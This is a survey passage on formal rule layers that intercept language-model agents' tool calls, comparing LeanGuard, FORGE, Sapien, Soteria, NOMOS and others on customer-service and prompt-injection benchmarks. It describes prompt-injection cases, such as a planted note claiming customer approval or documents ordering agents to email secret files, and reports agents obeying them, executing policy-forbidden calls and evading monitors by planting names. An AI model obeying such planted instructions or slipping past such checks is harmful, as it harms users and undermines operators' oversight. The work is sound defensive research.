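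## Rule layers around language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "cancel reservation RES123", that ordinary software carries out. In some ways, rules are easier to check for such an agent than for a car. Details such as an order number or refund amount are fields in the call, and most facts about the order are in a database, so the rule layer can read them directly instead of recognising them from camera images. Many rules concern the call itself, so checking them requires hardly any prediction. But the rules are usually first written in ordinary prose, and some facts, such as whether the customer agreed to a charge, are found only in a conversation.

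Like AgenticRei, the newer checkers intercept each call before it runs. Researchers test many of them on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent receives a written company policy, talks to a simulated customer and changes a database through its tools. The benchmark scores the final state of the database. Some of the tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of the failures in the airline tasks were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

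### An exchange request, step by step

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, present a checker whose policies are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In their main example, a customer wants to exchange an item and has to pay a price difference:

1. The agent looks up the order. The tool's output contains a note, planted by an attacker, which tells the agent to use a certain gift card and claims that the customer has approved. The agent obeys and proposes the exchange.
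2. LeanGuard intercepts the call and reads the database to find out who owns the order, whether it has arrived and which payment methods are on the account. It does not accept text inside a tool's output as evidence of approval.
3. It checks the rules and blocks the call, because the customer has not confirmed and the gift card is not on the account.
4. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".
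5. The customer confirms on a separate, trusted screen. The confirmation covers only this exchange with these details, and it works once.
6. The agent sends the call again. LeanGuard allows it and records it before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat the exchange if the connection fails and the outcome is unknown.

Let p₁, …, pₖ be the permits that apply to a call, r₁, …, rₘ the requirements and f₁, …, fₙ the prohibitions. LeanGuard allows the call only if

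(p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ) ∧ (no errors)

As in Arkin's governor, the absence of a prohibition is not enough to permit an action. The last condition adds a safeguard that Arkin's formula lacks by blocking the call on any error, including missing or malformed data. A record that is complete but wrong still passes. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, let the call through if one of their checks crashes.

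When LeanGuard refuses a call, it can also search for a repair. For example, if the agent tries to refund the wrong card, the search tries other payment methods and returns one only with a proof that the policy allows it. Of 1,613 recorded refusals, 252 were caused by the values in the call. The search repaired 88 of these, with a median time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases it redirected a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search only on recordings, so no agent has yet received a repair. The proof also does not show that the customer wanted the repaired call, and they may not have.

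### What the rules can express

Each rule in AgentSpec, an earlier rule language, has a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, a rule could trigger before the agent issues a refund, check whether the amount exceeds a limit, and block the call if it does. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that such rules cannot refer to data the tools store.

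In their example, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal, but the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the PayPal refund even though the policy was in its instructions. Agent-C, the team's own system, compares the requested method with the order record and blocks the refund. It can also enforce an order of events, such as letting the agent open an order only after a lookup has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

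Agent-C translates these rules into logical formulas. While the model is writing a call, a solver checks whether the history of calls would still satisfy the formulas with the new call added. Agent-C can go back and have an open-weight model rewrite a single argument, but it has to request the whole call again from a closed model.

Rules about order are not enough to prevent leaks. An email to an outsider may be harmless if it summarises a public document but harmful if the agent has also read a secret file. FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, introduced, therefore records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases:

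- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
- An action is denied if it sends data outside, is tainted and carries a secret.

The first two rules are recursive, so they track influence through any number of steps. But FORGE cannot determine which parts of a conversation the model used, so it treats each new message from the model as depending on the whole conversation. Once an agent has read both an untrusted web page and a secret file, these rules block every later email to an outsider, even one that uses neither.

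A general-purpose agent needs different rules for different requests. It should be allowed to send money if the user asks it to "refund the person who sent me money last week", but not if the user asks for a summary of their inbox. In *Sapien* (2026), Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to write a new policy for each request. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to list the recent transactions first, then lets it send money only to a sender and for an amount on that list. The model that writes the policy sees the user's request and the tools' documentation but no emails or web pages, so an attacker cannot use those to influence the model.

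All these systems judge one call at a time, so, like the normative supervisor, they can let an agent reach a point where it has no good action left. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole plan before the agent starts. The plan is a graph of steps with conditional branches, and the program verifier Dafny checks every path through it. In one example, an airline agent plans to look up a reservation, check that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. Dafny rejects the plan because it never checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, and the model has to revise it.

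A verified plan can also include duties. One of Soteria's rules requires an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards. A monitor that only blocks calls cannot enforce this rule, but Soteria can verify that every path to completion in the plan includes reading the file back. However, the agent is normally free to depart from the plan during the task. Soteria checks for unfinished duties at the end, but an agent that gives up early may still leave one undone.

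The systems also differ in what their designers guarantee:

| System | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Every call it lets through satisfies the specification | The specification is right |
| FORGE | No action runs if the policy derives a denial for it | Every action passes through FORGE, and its record of events and influences is accurate |
| Sapien | No call runs outside the permitted sequences | The model translates the request accurately, and the tools work as documented |
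| Soteria | Every run that follows a fully verified plan obeys the rules, and a monitor blocks calls that break them | The rules are right, and the tools do what their descriptions state |
| LeanGuard | Every allowed call satisfies the policy's definition in temporal logic | The policy is right, the facts are accurate, and every call passes through LeanGuard |

LeanGuard's guarantee covers the program that checks each call. Lean has verified that this program's decisions match the formal definition for every possible history. Of the five, only Soteria relies heavily on a transition model, because verifying a plan in advance requires assumptions about what each tool will do.

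AgentSpec offers no comparable guarantee, according to Kamath and colleagues. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and combines them in a probabilistic model. But Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *NOMOS* that a language model still reasons over the rules during the task, so each verdict depends partly on a learned judgement.

### Fewer violations, and sometimes more success

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 τ²-bench tasks, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted every task once without LeanGuard, once with refusals without feedback, and once with refusals that included feedback. The unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The guarded agents executed none, and LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in the two guarded conditions.

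The zero follows from the design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls it has approved. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard, 68.9% when it refused calls without feedback, and 70.9% when it gave feedback. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. Agents corrected 9.1% of refused actions with feedback and 5.5% without it.

The figure of 33 is a minimum, partly because the recordings of unguarded runs could not show whether the customer had consented. Yu and colleagues, using a different model, did count missing confirmations and found far more violations. Of the 353 database changes their unguarded agent made in the airline tasks, 234 (66%) broke a clause of the policy. With their rule layer, NOMOS, 3 of 116 changes did. The unguarded rate falls to 37% if one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, so nearly half of the violations measured without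 the rule layer depend on how a single clause is read.

Four teams measured task success with and without a rule layer in the same two τ²-bench domains. They used different models, so the useful comparison is within each row:

| Rule layer | Airline, without → with | Retail, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 29.6% → 42.0% | 62.5% → 57.8% (eight tasks) |
| NOMOS | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
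| FORGE | 74.7% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| LeanGuard with feedback | 68.8% → 71.2% | 73.9% → 66.0% |

Success rose in every airline comparison but in only one retail comparison, by about a point. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools. The airline tools carry out forbidden changes, which usually leave the database in the wrong final state, so blocking them gives the agent another chance to finish correctly. Many of the retail tools already reject forbidden calls, so a rule layer mostly repeats their checks and adds its own mistakes.

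Their airline experiment used gpt-4o-mini and four short programs that check a tool call against the database. In a repetition with 750 new runs per condition, the checks raised the success rate from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same improvement as before. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy does not allow. Because the checks read the facts from the database, agents with them solved this task in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 for agents without them.

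The checks varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but only two of the 42 calls blocked by the baggage check were real violations. Correct refusals did not always help. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The small decline in the retail test could be chance, but it came largely from a bug that blocked calls the agent had already corrected.

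To keep an agent from getting stuck after a refusal, Soteria shows it the remaining steps of the plan. He et al. tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks and recorded no violations. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks with Soteria. Its best result with any other method was 56% completed without a violation, using AgentSpec. When they added Soteria's parts one at a time, verified plans alone left 12 violations with one model and 22 with another, and adding the monitor eliminated these.

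Soteria did worse on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks. The team used 43 of these tasks, which involve files, documents and the command line. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of them without a rule layer and 18.6% with Soteria. But only 11.6% of the attempts without a rule layer were both successful and free of violations, so whether Soteria helped depends on how much a violation matters.

### Attacks through emails and documents

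Rule layers can also limit prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent a document containing instructions to email secret files to an outsider. An agent with a written warning against such leaks sent the files in all five trials, while an agent with FORGE sent them in none.

FORGE interfered more with ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a larger benchmark of such attacks. Agents with and without FORGE all had a defence that repeats the user's request. Adding FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when not under attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

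LeanGuard showed a similar trade-off on DTap, a benchmark with both planted instructions and malicious users. Direct attacks succeeded in 57.9% of unguarded runs and 5.9% of guarded ones. But the team had allowed the agents only to read data, so success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because few of them require changing data. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%.

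LeanGuard allowed no change to any record in the 289 attacks that still succeeded against it. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. A layer that checks only tool calls cannot prevent this kind of harm.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien more strictly, by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and checking whether each task's policy would leave any way to carry out the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon. Agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks with Sapien as without it. But Sapien can't stop an injection that makes the agent quit working, because there is no forbidden call to block.

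### Turning a written policy into rules

The guarantees all depend on the formal rules matching the written policy. Language models now draft many of these rules, and Yu and colleagues measured how often the drafts are defective. They had a model with 26 billion parameters read the airline and retail policies five times each. Of the 79 rules it proposed for the airline, 29 (37%) named real tools but could not work properly. Of the 53 it proposed for retail, 7 (13%) had the same problem.

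One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. An airline rule required the customer's confirmation even for tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status. Other rules depended on arguments that their tools do not have.

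NOMOS finds these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, which needs no theorem prover or further language model. It repairs some rules and rejects others, drops rules that appear in too few of the five readings, and merges duplicates. This left ten rules for the airline and five for retail. In a separate test without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

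A rule can also run correctly but misstate the policy it encodes. One telecom policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time they are appropriate. The rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations in which unguarded agents had succeeded. It would have blocked 47 of those agents' 49 payment requests.

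The replay flags a rule only if the rule would refuse at least 90% of such calls to a tool, so it misses less frequent errors. For example, the airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy booking but allows changing the cabin, and the generated rule blocked both. The team's hand-written reference rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The team found it by having another model review the refusals and then checking the conversations.

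Missing rules are harder to notice because they never block anything. In the retail tasks, 40 violations got past NOMOS, and two clauses that it had no rule for accounted for 21 of them. Yu and colleagues also cite AgentSpec's results for rules that a language model wrote for embodied agents such as robots. Those rules had a precision of about 96% and a recall of about 71%, which suggests that omissions were more common than false alarms.

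Language models can also misclassify rules written in legal language. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) used a language model to sort the sentences of a university's policies into obligations, permissions, prohibitions and sentences that state no rule, with 86.9% accuracy. On lease contracts, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and its score for permissions was only 0.04. The team attributes this to phrases such as "shall be entitled to", which grant a permission but contain "shall", a word that usually signals a duty. A rule layer built from such output could require tenants to do things they are only allowed to do.

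Human review helps, but it doesn't catch every error. The Soteria team spent a few hours on each benchmark reviewing the policy clause by clause, and still found wrong and missing rules later while auditing its results. Small differences between a policy and its formal rules are easy to overlook. The refund rule that Kamath and colleagues print for Agent-C accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking that the card is on the customer's account, although the policy requires an existing gift card.

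A system that reports no violations of its own formal rules may therefore still violate the written policy. To estimate how often this happens, Sankar and colleagues had the largest Qwen model compare the executed calls with the original text. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and feedback, although LeanGuard had approved every call in the guarded runs. A review of the 88 flagged guarded runs found that the model was sometimes wrong because it had ignored trusted data. In other cases, the Lean policy had no rule for a clause in the written policy, such as a limit on how much mobile data a customer may add.

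### Where the facts come from

NOMOS takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. If the agent writes "the user has approved this transfer", the fact store does not change. In 122 of 288 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent proposed a call with the attacker's account number or password, and NOMOS blocked every one. Without NOMOS, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded.

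Even with trustworthy sources, the system needs rules for what counts as a request. NOMOS treats a payment as requested if the user named the recipient or has paid them before. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent followed an attacker's instruction to make a payment but sent it to someone the user had paid before, and NOMOS allowed it. Other changes can count as requested if the user's messages contain a word such as "update". These constitutive rules are much cruder than the duty they support.

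The same strictness can block legitimate work. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. NOMOS blocks the payment because an attacker could have written that document. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Success fell much more in some other parts of AgentDojo, where ordinary tasks often require the agent to act on names or addresses it has found by reading.

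LeanGuard requires a formal record of the customer's consent, but its proofs do not cover how a conversation becomes such a record. In the τ²-bench experiments, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen, so the rule layer was checking that model's judgement about consent. The model made some mistakes, including an approval that left out the customer's payment limit.

A rule about earlier actions also needs a record of them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested a temporal-logic monitor by replaying recorded runs through it. Each of its five general rules requires approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in a set of AgentDojo recordings, but also 29.3% of the runs without an attack. It flagged 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, each of which combines several harmless-looking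 calls.

The false alarms came mainly from gaps in the recordings. AgentDojo's recordings do not include approvals, so the rule "delete only after approval" flags every deletion, and a simple list of risky actions would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs, because both involve payments. The recordings also lack timestamps, so they cannot be used to test a rule such as "approval must be less than 24 hours old". The researchers propose a standard record with twelve fields to fill these gaps.

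A more complete record gives attackers more to forge. The researchers also tested rules that check whether a payee or recipient appeared earlier in the run. Planting one line of text that mentioned the name hid 94–99% of the runs that a simple version of these rules would otherwise have flagged. Accepting the name only from the lookup that should supply it stopped this attack without reducing detection or adding false alarms.
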